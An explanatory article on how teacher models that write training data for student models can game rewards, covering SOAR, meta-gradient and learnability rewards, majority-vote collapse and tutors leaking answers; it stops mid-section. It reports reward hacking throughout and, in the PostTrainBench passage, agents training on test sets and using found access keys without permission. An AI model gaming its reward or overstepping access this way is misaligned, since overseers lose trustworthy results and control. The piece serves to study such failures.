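# How teacher models game rewards for student improvement, and how to prevent it

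## How a teacher model earns reward from its student's results

In machine learning, a teacher is a model that writes or selects training material for another model, the student. Developers commonly have a large model write training text for a smaller one without training the large model further. Some newer systems train the teacher too. The developer trains a student on each batch of the teacher's material, tests the student, and converts the result into a reward that is used to adjust the teacher. Over many rounds, the teacher should learn to produce whatever helps its student most, including exercises that no person would have thought to write.

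A teacher games its reward when the student's test score rises without the student learning what the developer intended. The teacher might pass along the test answers, or happen upon material that raises one particular student's score but wouldn't work on any other student. The teacher doesn't need to plan any of this, because training reinforces whatever earned reward. If a shortcut earns more than good teaching, the teacher learns the shortcut.

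A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, which training changes in small steps. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and an update to the weights makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics, the rule usually just checks the final answer. This works badly on problems the model never solves, because every attempt scores zero and the update has no correct answer to make more likely.

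### One round of SOAR

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built a system called SOAR to get a model past this obstacle. They guessed that a model unable to solve a hard calculus problem might still be able to write easy chain-rule exercises, and that practicing on those could help it solve the hard problem. Teacher and student both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model with about three billion weights. The hard problems are competition mathematics problems that this model failed in all 128 attempts. MATH, one of the two sources, supplied 359 problems for use during training and 360 for the final test.

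Each round begins with the teacher responding to a fixed prompt that lists seven topics, from prealgebra to precalculus, and asks for one original, challenging problem with its answer. The prompt includes none of the hard problems. It also includes no sample problems, because in early trials the teacher often copied them. The teacher writes 256 question-answer pairs this way, and the software divides them into four datasets of 64. A filter removes badly formatted pairs, but nothing checks whether the answers are correct.

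The next stage is the inner loop, in which the student trains on one batch of the teacher's material. Four copies of the current student train separately on each of the four datasets, which produces 16 slightly different students. Each copy trains by reinforcement learning for 10 steps and earns the most reward when its answers match the teacher's. Ten steps are enough to change the student measurably without using much compute.

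The software then draws 64 hard problems from the training half. These are the reward questions, the ones that determine the teacher's reward. Each trained student answers them, and so does the baseline student, the copy that has not seen the new material. The reward for a dataset X is

R(X) = Acc(student trained on X) − Acc(baseline student)

where Acc is the share of the 64 questions that a student answers correctly. This is a measured-gain reward: score after training minus score before. If the baseline solves one question and the trained student solves three, R(X) is 2/64, or about 0.03. Short training runs vary by luck, so SOAR averages the reward over the four students that trained on the same dataset.

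Finally the teacher itself takes a training step. This is the outer loop, in which the teacher learns from the rewards that successive inner loops return. SOAR compares each dataset with the other three from the same round:

A(X) = R(X) − average R of the other three datasets

Suppose the four rewards are 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01. The best dataset gets an advantage of 0.02, so the update makes all 64 of its pairs more likely. The worst gets −0.02, so its pairs become less likely. A useless question in a good dataset gets the same advantage as the other questions in it. All four rewards subtract the same baseline score, so it cancels out when they are compared. Within a round, the teacher's update therefore depends only on how the four students' scores compare on those 64 questions.

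After the round, SOAR discards the 16 trained students and returns the student to its earlier weights. If that always happened, the teacher would spend the whole run teaching the same beginner. SOAR therefore has a promotion rule, which does depend on the baseline. Promotion happens when the average reward over the three most recent rounds exceeds 0.01, a low threshold that amounts to about two-thirds of one extra correct answer per student. The software then takes the round's best dataset, picks the student with the median score among the four that trained on it, and makes that student the new baseline. Using the median keeps one lucky run from setting the baseline. The software also adds the winning dataset to a store of useful questions.

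In one run on HARP, the other source of problems, the reward fluctuated around zero, then rose from round 18 to round 27 and triggered a promotion. It then fell because the stronger baseline had less to gain from the same kind of question. A second rise led to another promotion at about round 86. No run had more than four promotions. A falling reward may therefore mean that the student has improved, so the reward curve alone is a poor guide to whether teaching is going well.

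The method improved results on the held-back MATH problems. Promoted students found a correct answer within 32 attempts on 18.1% of them, compared with 9.6% for students trained directly on the hard problems. Each run took a lot of computing power for such a small model, using 32 high-end graphics processors for at least two days.

### Training the teacher by a number or by a gradient

SOAR's teacher receives one number per dataset. Engineers call this a black-box reward because the teacher's update doesn't use how the student arrived at its score, which questions it got right, or what changed in its weights.

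The alternative is to use calculus to compute the meta-gradient, which measures how the student's final score would change if any part of its training data, or any training setting, changed slightly. This is possible in principle because the student's final weights result from a long chain of arithmetic on that data. But it means working backwards through every step of the student's training, which takes a great deal of memory and time, so Sundaram and colleagues chose a plain numerical reward instead.

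Earlier researchers, most recently Engstrom and colleagues in 2025, had found ways to do the calculation at the scale of language models. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, took over that technique and used its results as rewards for a teacher that writes training text. Text poses a difficulty here, since nobody can change a word by one per cent. Their method instead attaches an importance weight wᵢ to each training example, sets every weight to 1, and asks how much the target measure Φ would move if example i counted slightly more:

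rᵢ = ∂Φ/∂wᵢ, evaluated where every w = 1

That derivative becomes the reward for example i, and ordinary reinforcement learning then updates the teacher. The teacher still learns from scalar rewards, but each example now has its own, calculated using the student's internal workings. With 64 pairs, the teacher would get 64 separate rewards, whereas SOAR provides one.

Their oddest experiment shows how much control this gives. A teacher paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and the researchers used meta-gradients to reward it for paraphrases that would push a 21-by-21 patch of the student's weights into the pattern of a QR code. The prompt contained nothing about a QR code. After training on the paraphrases, the student (GPT-2, an early, small language model) had the QR code in its weights.

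The control also depended on the details of the student's training. In a related experiment with a smaller picture, the only perfect result came when the researchers traced the gradient through 96 training steps with Adam, a common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Teachers whose meta-gradients came from a simpler optimiser failed.

A teacher trained by meta-gradients gets far more precise information about its student than one trained on a black-box reward, and it can presumably use that information to find exploits as easily as good lessons. The QR code shows that ordinary-looking training text can have very specific effects, and that training can find such text without anyone describing it to the teacher. It isn't direct evidence of gaming, because the researchers asked for the code. A black-box reward makes the search slower and less informed, but 200 rounds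 of selection can still favour a trick that nobody designed.

There is a compromise between the two. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, considered both routes impractical for training large models round by round: black-box search repeats the student's training for every proposal, and exact meta-gradients require differentiating through it. Their system predicts the effect of a question from a single small step. If θ stands for the student's weights, Δθ for the change that training would make, and J for the student's performance on the target task, then

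J(θ + Δθ) ≈ J(θ) + ∇J(θ) · Δθ

The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which the student's weights would have to move to improve its performance on 800 real science questions. The teacher's reward for a question is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the direction in which training on the question would move the weights. The reward is 1 when the two directions match and negative when the training would worsen performance on the 800 questions. Every reward depends on those 800 questions, although they never appear in the teacher's prompt. The reward measures a predicted improvement that holds for one very small training step, but longer training is not guaranteed to produce the predicted gain.

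### Where gaming can enter

It is easiest to see the openings with the reward formula written out in full:

R(X) = Acc(θ′(X); Q) − Acc(θ; Q)

Here θ is the student before training, θ′(X) is the same student after training on the teacher's data, and Q is the set of reward questions. The developer wants a student that is better at mathematics, but the formula measures something narrower, and each part of it allows the reward to differ from the student's actual improvement.

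Many systems don't use θ′(X) because computing it takes a lot of computation. They use a learnability reward instead, which favours questions that the student currently answers correctly about half the time, and they don't check later performance. Chen and colleagues point out that a question can look suitably difficult because its wording is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. In the SOAR researchers' own comparison, SOAR's measured gain was a steadier reward than learnability, but it doesn't measure whether answers are correct either. When the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge the questions in SOAR's store, it judged only about a third to have correct answers. The students still improved, so wrong answers alone aren't evidence of gaming, but they do mean that a high reward is weak evidence that the material is sound.

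**What the student sees when tested.** SOAR's student sees only the question, so anything it gained from the teacher has to be in its weights. Other designs also show the student the teacher's words. In *Sherpa* (2026), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, the teacher tutors a student whose weights never change. The reward is the student's success rate on a problem when it can see the tutoring conversation, minus its success rate when it can't. Like SOAR's reward, this is a difference, but here the teacher can earn full reward by stating the answer, so the researchers had to add a checker that blocks any message containing it.

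The question set Q is finite, so training data can improve the student's results on those questions more than its mathematics in general. This can happen even if the teacher never sees the questions. SOAR draws 64 problems at a time from the 359 in its MATH training half, so over 200 rounds it uses each problem about 36 times to compute rewards. Noise in the individual scores adds to the problem, because a dataset can win a round by chance.

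The formula calculates the teacher's reward from one particular student, θ. If that student has an unusual weakness, data that fix it will score well but may not help any other student. In SOAR, formatting could be such a weakness, because the student earns partial credit in the inner loop for putting its final answer in the required box, and almost any well-formed question lets it practice that. Sundaram and colleagues considered whether format could explain their results. Students learned less reliably from an untrained teacher's questions, which had passed the same format filter, so format was not the full explanation. They also trained new students on the stored questions, which is a more general check on whether the questions help only the original student.

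In both SOAR and INFUSER, the teacher and student start with identical weights. Two copies of a model may respond in the same way to a pattern that a different model would ignore. If both keep training together, they could also develop a shared code that raises the score but that no other learner could use. This counts as collusion here, even if neither model intends it. SOAR limits the opportunity by discarding its students after each round, but a promoted student is kept, along with whatever it has learned. INFUSER updates both models throughout training.

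### Agents told to raise a score

In all of these systems the reward changes the teacher's weights, but some very similar work has no such step. In *DataEnvGym*, Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4o write training data for smaller students over repeated rounds, and added the student's mistakes to its prompt after each round. They call the student's performance a reward signal, but GPT-4o's weights never changed. It was following instructions with feedback. The feedback was useful, as one student's score on MATH rose from 15.8% to 23.4% when GPT-4o could read the student's errors, and only to 19.8% when it was given random training examples instead.

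AI agents that train other models can also cheat. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics processor to raise a small model's score on a named benchmark. Some agents trained the model on the test set. Others downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used access keys they had found to generate data without permission.

The agents could take these shortcuts because they had information about which score to raise and access to the test. SOAR's teacher had neither, so any exploit would have had to come from trial and selection. The remedies therefore differ. Blocking access to the test files does a lot to restrain an agent with instructions and a computer, but a teacher trained on a score can fit the test without ever opening a file.

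*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of tasks in which an agent has to improve another model. The tasks are built so that records of the agent's work can be used to train the agent itself. If those records include runs that succeeded through a shortcut, training on them could lead an agent that occasionally takes shortcuts to take them routinely.

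In the reverse problem, called teacher hacking, a student trained to imitate a teacher exploits the teacher's flaws. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, and *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students fell into repetitive loops, which their teachers then predicted with growing confidence.

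## What to reward: difficulty, progress or measured gain

SOAR trains 16 students in every round, which takes a lot of compute, so many developers instead reward the teacher for something easier to measure, such as how difficult its questions are for the current student, or how much the student's error drops on material it has just practised. Each of these rewards has its own degenerate curriculum, a series of tasks that earns the teacher reward but teaches the student little. Researchers found most of these problems in work on mazes and small networks, before anyone trained a language model to write questions.

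### Rewarding difficulty

The simplest idea is to reward the teacher when the student fails, since a student that fails presumably has something to learn. If p is the student's success rate on a task, the reward is 1 − p. The reward is highest when p is zero, and the easiest way for the teacher to achieve that is to set an impossible task. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, using a program that placed obstacles in a maze for a learning agent to cross. When the program was rewarded for the agent's failure, it produced mazes with unreachable goals. A teacher that writes mathematics problems can make them similarly impossible by leaving out a number the student needs.

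Their remedy, PAIRED, adds a second agent:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

U is the score an agent earns in a given maze. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is another learner that shares the maze builder's reward. Regret is the gap between what a choice earned and what the best choice would have earned. Here the antagonist's score stands in for the best possible score. The builder earns reward only when the antagonist does better than the protagonist, so it earns nothing for a maze with no way through, where both agents score zero. As the protagonist catches up, the builder has to make harder mazes to keep earning reward. Agents trained this way coped better with unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random or worst-case ones.

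Regret rules out unsolvable tasks, but it can be hard to estimate. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues let both agents try each maze several times, then subtracted the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best. This is reasonable for mazes, where results depend mostly on skill, but it would overestimate regret in a game where each attempt is decided by a coin toss. Suppose two identical agents each play five times, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The antagonist's best score would be 1 in 31 cases out of 32, while the protagonist's average would be expected to be 0.5. The estimated regret would therefore average about 0.47, even though neither agent can improve.

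Later systems dropped the second agent and estimated regret from the student's own record. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the two most common estimates on a simulated robot that had to find its way past obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each level's estimated regret with the robot's actual results. The first estimate is the robot's best score on a level minus the score it predicts for itself. It rose slightly with the success rate and was unrelated to whether the level was at the edge of the robot's ability. The second estimate measures how far results exceed predictions, and it was so noisy that it gave high priority to levels the robot had already solved.

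In this case, the teacher kept assigning tasks the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicted its own scores badly because it could see so little of its surroundings. Regret itself worked well in settings simple enough for them to calculate it exactly.

### Rewarding questions the student gets right half the time

In place of estimated regret, Rutherford and colleagues ranked levels by

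learnability = p(1 − p)

The first factor, p, is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and the second, 1 − p, is the room left for improvement. Their product is zero for tasks the agent always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. By default, the method tries out 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of the agent's training levels from those. It beat the regret-based methods in all four settings tested.

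The formula also suits the reinforcement learning algorithm that SOAR's student uses, which compares several attempts at the same question and learns nothing from them if they all earn the same reward. For a right-or-wrong result, p(1 − p) is the variance, a measure of how much the attempts differ. But variance doesn't show why they differ. Suppose a teacher asks, "I tossed a coin this morning. Was it heads or tails?" and fills in the answer key at random. The student is right half the time, so the teacher earns 0.25, the maximum. The student could memorise the answer to that question, but the teacher can ask about a different coin in the next round, and p for new coins will stay at 0.5 however long the student trains.

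The reward for a useful type of question falls as the student learns to answer it. If practice raises the student's success rate on chain-rule exercises from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward for writing more of them falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The teacher can respond by writing harder exercises, which is what the developer wants, or by asking the student to predict coin flips, where the reward stays high because the student can't improve. The ambiguous questions that Chen and colleagues warned about have the same effect, since a competent student may pick the wrong reading half the time however much it learns, and they are harder to spot.

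The simulated robot was mostly safe from this because its results depended on skill and its levels came from a random generator that wasn't trained to raise the learnability score. A teacher that writes its own questions and answers has neither protection.

Changing the reward formula changes which success rate earns the most, and so which questions exploit it best. The learnability reward in SOAR's comparison uses 1 − s instead of p(1 − p), where s is the share of the student's 32 attempts at a question that succeed, and gives zero if every attempt fails. This reward is highest for a question the student gets right once in 32 attempts. A coin question would earn only about 0.5, while a question whose key is a random digit would earn about 0.87 on average, assuming the student guesses evenly among the ten digits.

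Sundaram and colleagues took this reward from earlier self-play systems such as *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which one model both sets coding problems and solves them. Even without gaming, it is doubtful that a 50% success rate is the right target. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave the problem-setting role in *Absolute Zero* a reward that peaks at 50%, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. Random answer keys can't explain the drop, because the system checks each proposed task and establishes its correct solution before the model trains on it.

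### Rewarding progress

A developer could instead reward the teacher for each change in the student's score. If every round uses the same fixed test, and s₀, s₁, … are the scores, the rewards over T rounds add up to

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_T − s_{T−1}) = s_T − s₀

When the teacher's reward is the change in the student's score at each step, the rewards form a telescoping sum, so every score between the first and the last cancels. This protects against one kind of gaming, in which the teacher earns extra reward by making the student forget and relearn. For example, if a student's scores go 0, 60, 20, 60, the rewards are +60, −40 and +40, which total 60, the student's overall gain.

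Suppose the developer counts only the rises, perhaps to avoid punishing the teacher for bad luck. The teacher then earns 100 points for the same student's gain of 60. Ten more rounds of forgetting and relearning would bring the total to 500, with the student still at 60. Training on this reward would favour a teacher whose new lessons make the student forget the old ones.

The cancellation works only if the test stays the same, every fall in score counts in full, and the teacher's reward covers the whole run. Two well-known methods from 2017 met these conditions only in part. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) describes a teacher that chooses among ready-made tasks, such as adding numbers of different lengths or crossing rooms in the video game Minecraft. The researchers pointed out that their rewards telescope. In one of their two versions, the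 software tests a task only when the student practises it, and the reward is the change in score since the last practice. The total for each task is therefore the student's score when it last practised that task. If the teacher never sets the task again and the student forgets it, the teacher loses no reward. The other version tests all the tasks after every step, so it counts the loss.

Matiisen and colleagues dealt with forgetting separately, by choosing tasks according to the absolute size of recent score changes, so that a task gets more practice whether its score is falling or rising. This improved almost all of their algorithms. It was safe because the rule only reacted to score changes, and nobody was training the teacher to produce bigger ones. Rewarding the teacher for absolute changes would be worse than counting only the rises, because the student in the example would earn its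 teacher 60 + 40 + 40 = 140 points.

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) compares several measures of progress. The most direct, prediction gain, is the drop in the network's error on a batch of examples when it trains on that batch. The software measures the error just before and just after each training step, so it misses anything the network forgets while training on other tasks. Suppose a network's score on task A rises from 0 to 60, falls to 20 while it practises task B, and returns to 60 when it practises A again. The software records gains of 60 and 40 for task A, but not the 40-point loss between them.

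One of their alternatives, mean prediction gain, measures the change on a task drawn at random from the whole set. This reward reflects the slip on average, but it is noisier.

Their software also rescaled rewards to lie between −1 and 1, clipping the most extreme fifth at each end to those limits. This limits the influence of outliers, but the sum of rewards no longer telescopes. Suppose the cut-offs fall at −10 and +10 points. A student that drops 40 points at once and recovers in four steps of 10 ends where it began, yet it earns one reward of −1 and four of +1, for a total of 3. Graves and colleagues report no such cycle. Their selection algorithm rated tasks by their recent rewards and did not plan sequences, so it was unlikely to find one.

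Prediction gain has a second weakness, which they worked out mathematically. For small training steps of size α,

expected prediction gain = true expected progress + α × (variance of the gradient)

Prediction gain, the drop in error on an example after training on it, is biased towards noisy tasks. If the examples are random noise, their gradients point in different directions and cancel out, so the student makes no true progress. But training on an example almost always reduces the error on that same example, so prediction gain is still positive. Between two tasks that teach equally well, the noisier one therefore scores higher. Testing on a second example from the same task removes this bias. For the same reason, measured gain is calculated on questions the student didn't train on.

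In the experiments, prediction gain did well despite its bias. It was the most consistent signal for conventionally trained networks, and it helped more than the unbiased version on a set of question-answering tasks. When the available texts varied in structure, training with prediction gain gradually shifted towards the more structured ones. But the tasks were fixed in advance and none had been written to exploit the bias, whereas a language model that writes its own material can keep adding noise.

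A stricter rule that punished every loss of skill could penalise good teaching. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves that a curriculum cannot speed up learning without causing some forgetting, because the best weights for the easy tasks differ from the best weights for the final one. The proof assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface, which neural networks don't have, so it is at most a guide to how they behave. It suggests testing the student on the problems the developer cares about and letting it forget the exercises it used to learn them.

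### Measured gain against learnability

Measured gain follows that advice, and SOAR compares it most directly with a reward that takes less compute. Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers on the 1 − s learnability reward and eight on measured gain, four using MATH problems and four using HARP. To test each teacher, they drew 128 questions from it and trained new students on those together with the real hard problems. They also tested an untrained teacher and the promoted questions, the winning datasets that SOAR had stored during training.

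The Vendi score in the table estimates how many distinct meanings a set of 128 questions contains, so 128 copies of one question would score 1. The last two columns give the share of held-back problems that students solved within 32 attempts, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Source of questions | Vendi score | Well-posed questions | Correct answers | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
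| None (hard problems only) | – | – | – | 9.6% ± 2.6 | 8.2% ± 1.0 |
| Untrained teacher | 34.91 | 53.6% | 23.2% | – | – |
| Learnability teachers | 10.82 | 63.5% | 55.5% | 14.1% ± 7.5 | 9.6% ± 2.1 |
| Measured-gain teachers | 31.99 (MATH), 34.66 (HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% | 19.1% ± 3.7 | 11.2% ± 1.7 |
| Promoted questions | 28.33 | 64.6% | 32.8% | 18.9% ± 5.3 | 12.3% ± 2.0 |

Training with the learnability reward removed more than two-thirds of the variety in the teacher's questions, probably because of how that reward is calculated. SOAR scores each question separately and averages the scores, so 64 near-copies of a high-scoring question earn as much as 64 different questions with the same score. Measured gain depends on what the student learns from the whole dataset, and ten training steps on near-copies of one question are unlikely to help much on competition problems. The learnability reward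 rose smoothly during training while variety fell, so the reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

One of the three learnability teachers collapsed. Students trained on its questions improved little or not at all on MATH, HARP or OlympiadBench, a third set of problems that wasn't used to train any teacher. Students learned very well from some of the other learnability teachers' questions, which is why the standard deviation on MATH is so large. None of the eight measured-gain teachers collapsed like this.

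That is weak evidence about how often each reward fails. If one of the eleven teachers had been bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there would still have been a 3 in 11 chance (27%) that it was one of the three trained on learnability. The loss of variety is firmer evidence, because the gap is large and variety declined as the learnability runs progressed. The measured-gain teachers' advantage in teaching depended on the test. On OlympiadBench, students of the learnability teachers solved 9.1% of problems, compared with 9.0% for students of the measured-gain teachers trained on MATH and 11.1% for students of those trained on HARP.

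### Wrong answers that still teach

The table's oddest result is that students learned more from the promoted questions than from the learnability teachers' questions, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the promoted questions' answers correct far less often. One of SOAR's questions defined f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) and asked for "the value of x", with 2 as the answer, although there was no equation to solve.

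The learnability teachers probably had more correct answers because a question earns them nothing if the student never matches the key. When a key is wrong, a student that works the problem properly will never match it, so this rule acts as a crude answer check. Measured gain has no such check. A quarter of the promoted questions were sound except for an arithmetic error, compared with 5.7% of the learnability teachers' questions.

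Wrong answer keys may do less harm than one would expect, for a similar reason. If none of the student's attempts match the key, they all get nearly the same reward and the student's weights barely change, so the question is mostly wasted. A wrong key does harm when the student makes the same mistake as the teacher and gets rewarded for it, which is quite possible when both start from the same weights. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a student that is stuck, the topic, structure and variety of the questions matter more than the answers. But they report no run in which students train on the same questions with corrected answers, so it's unclear how much the errors hold back learning.

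The evidence is mostly against this being gaming, since a trick that worked only on the reward questions wouldn't help students with other problems. New students who trained on the promoted questions did better on problems that had played no part in the reward. They also did better on OlympiadBench, solving 12.0% of problems after training on the HARP questions and 10.6% after the MATH ones, compared with 6.9% for students who trained on hard problems alone.

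However, the results can't show exactly what the students learned. Reinforcement learning sometimes improves language models for reasons unrelated to the lesson. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which examines when unverified rewards can replace verified ones, lists meaningless rewards and contamination (test questions in the training data) among the causes other researchers have found. It also notes that reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen abilities the model already has. SOAR's new students were all copies of the same Llama model, so the questions may have brought out something specific to that model. Even if the questions are good practice for a stuck student, they would be unsuitable for a textbook.

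### Collapse when the student marks its own work

Some self-play systems have no answer key, so they treat the student's most common answer to a question as correct. The success rate p then measures how often the student gives its most common answer, and a teacher that looks for questions with p near one half will find ones that confuse the student as well as ones it is learning to answer.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied the student's side of this arrangement, using existing problems and no teacher. Their model answered each problem 32 times and earned a reward whenever an answer matched the majority. At first, accuracy on held-back tests roughly doubled, and on two of the three training sets the model kept pace with one that trained on the real answers. On the third and hardest set, a collection of 17,398 mostly competition problems,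 accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the full reward because identical answers always agree.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward, the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a question converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

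A developer who tests a model trained by majority vote only on unrelated benchmarks could miss such a collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after they collapsed in mathematics, and found that those trained by majority vote scored about the same as before on coding and general-knowledge tests. The paper suggests that these models had learned to insert a wrong but consistent final answer while their reasoning stayed largely intact. Models trained to maximise their own confidence, however, got worse at the other tasks too.

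The choice of model also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested both kinds of self-marking, majority voting and the model's own confidence, on several small models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model used in SOAR, got worse at MATH under both while its training reward rose. Only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable with majority voting, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for its own confidence.

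Shafayat and colleagues found three things that helped. Real answers for 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop training. Setting the answer labels before training, using the original model's majority votes, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even over three passes through the data. The first two remedies rely on something the student's training can't change. Measured gain does the same for the teacher by basing its reward on real problems with known answers.

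Self-play with checked answers has a milder problem. In their study of *Absolute Zero*, Chae and colleagues saw a collapse in entropy, meaning that the model's outputs became less varied. The trained model still solved more problems than the original when given only a few attempts. With many attempts the original did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The problems the model set also got harder over time, as intended. When the researchers stopped training the problem-setting role, entropy stayed higher, so training both roles seems to speed up the loss of variety. The study did not find a sudden collapse in performance, although Sundaram and colleagues cite it, alongside that of Shafayat and colleagues, as evidence of one.

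### Limits of the evidence for measured gain

SOAR's comparison covers a single model with three billion weights, one subject and a small number of teachers. It tests only one version of the learnability reward, which is highest when the student rarely succeeds. The results might differ for p(1 − p) or for a version with a bonus for variety. Testing the variety bonus would be especially useful, because if it fixed most of what went wrong with the learnability teachers, developers could avoid much of the computation needed to train so many students.

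The runs were also short. Sundaram and colleagues stopped at 200 rounds because of cost, and they evaluated the HARP teachers at round 170, about when rewards had begun to decline in early runs. The majority-vote model seemed to be training well for hundreds of steps before it collapsed. Steps and rounds aren't comparable between the two systems, but a run that is going well when it stops could still fail if continued, for example because the teacher slowly overfits the reward questions.

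Nobody in these studies deliberately tried to break the measured-gain reward. The SOAR teachers began as an ordinary language model and may never have happened on a trick that raised their reward, so training may have had none to reinforce. A harder test would start with a teacher already trained to write near-copies or questions with random answers, and check whether training it on measured gain stops this behavior.

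## Preventing the teacher from giving the answer away

SOAR has to train students before it can compute a reward. Many developers skip this training by putting the teacher's explanation or hint in the student's prompt, testing the student immediately, and rewarding the teacher for any improvement. As with *Sherpa*'s tutor, the teacher can earn that reward most easily by stating the answer.

Suppose a student model has a 20% chance of solving a problem. If the teacher explains the method, the student's chance rises to 50% on that problem and to 40% on a similar one attempted without the explanation. If the teacher gives the answer, the student copies it, and its chance rises to 95% on that problem but stays at 20% on the similar one. A teacher rewarded for improvement on the original problem earns 0.30 for the explanation and 0.75 for the answer, although the student learned nothing from the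 answer.

### Subtracting the student's unaided score

Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST*, trained a small teacher to write instructions for a larger student whose weights never change. In mathematics, the teacher had 1.5 billion weights and the student 7 billion. The reward for a set of instructions is

r = (student's average score with the instructions) − s

where s is the student's average score over 10 unaided attempts at the same question. The subtraction has a use: the reward is positive only if the instructions helped, so the teacher gets no credit for questions the student could already solve.

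Subtracting s does nothing to prevent leakage, because s is the same whatever the teacher writes. In the example, subtracting 0.20 turns scores of 0.95 and 0.50 into rewards of 0.75 and 0.30, so the bare answer still earns 0.45 more. WST's training algorithm also compares each message with others about the same question, so s cancels out, just as the baseline does within a round of SOAR.

Ge and colleagues report a 98% improvement on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. They don't describe checking whether the teacher's instructions contained answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the teacher supplying them. A small teacher often gets answers wrong, and leaking a wrong answer would mislead the student, but this discourages leaks only on questions the teacher can't solve. Someone who always uses the two models together may not care which one found the answer,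 but it matters for the paper's claim that small models can unlock latent abilities in larger ones.

### Penalising leaks

A developer can instead subtract a penalty when the teacher gives the answer away. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor that discusses a mathematics problem with a student model. They then tested the student on the same problem with the conversation still in view. The reward is

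r = solve rate − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

The judges are language models that check for leaked solutions and unhelpful tutoring, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With no penalty, training raised the share of conversations containing a leaked solution from 29.3% to 89.5%, and the tutor improved the student's solve rate by 36.2 percentage points. With λ at 0.75, the tutor leaked the solution in 10.6% of conversations and improved the solve rate by 25.3 points. Leakage didn't fall steadily as λ rose, so finding a good value takes trial and error. Tutors trained with a low penalty also gave away all but the last step, for example by asking "2+3=?", which left the student only a simple sum.

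The penalty λ has to outweigh the advantage of giving the answer away. If the judges catch a share d of leaks, the bare answer in the example earns 0.95 − dλ on average, while the explanation earns 0.50, so the explanation earns more only if dλ is above 0.45. With perfect judges, any λ above 0.45 is enough, but if they miss half the leaks, λ has to exceed 0.9. Training also favours the kinds of leak the judges miss, so d may fall during the run. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a judge from a different model family for the final evaluation, to avoid relying on one that the tutor had learned to satisfy.

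It can be hard to decide what counts as a leak, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, dealt with this in earlier work on models that explain their own outputs. They scored an explanation by how much it helped a second model, the simulator, to predict the first model's output. An explanation counted as leaking if the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. By this test, people's own explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, so throwing out every leak would have left very little. Hase and colleagues scored the two groups separately:

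LAS₀ = average improvement in the simulator's accuracy from non-leaking explanations

LAS₁ = average improvement from leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose 900 leaking explanations raise accuracy by 30 points and 100 non-leaking ones lower it by 10. The ordinary average gain is 26 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is only 10.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (LAS, 2020) also trained models to write explanations that helped the simulator, with a penalty for leaking the answer. In one case leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2%, but only one of the method's four changes in LAS was statistically significant. Human reviewers may not be much help in preventing leaks, because crowdworkers preferred explanations that leaked, and leakage was the best predictor of their ratings. Later work cites the metric, including *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studies whether an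 explanation helps people predict a model's answers to altered versions of a question.

### Changing the question and hiding the teacher's words

Tutoring researchers have also started to test students on altered questions. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), Macina, Kapur and Sachan tested the student on an unseen variant of the question it had discussed with the tutor. After discussing the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, the student had to find the sum for 34,034. They also replaced everything the tutor had said with "(hidden)", so the student could use only what it had written itself. The tutor received a fixed reward of −0.2 whenever a judge found that it had made a factual error or given away the solution.

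The researchers removed these measures one at a time, each time training a tutor with four billion weights. The gain in the table is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved on the new problem, so going from 20% to 40% counts as 0.25, because the student gained 20 of a possible 80 points. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model scored the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's.

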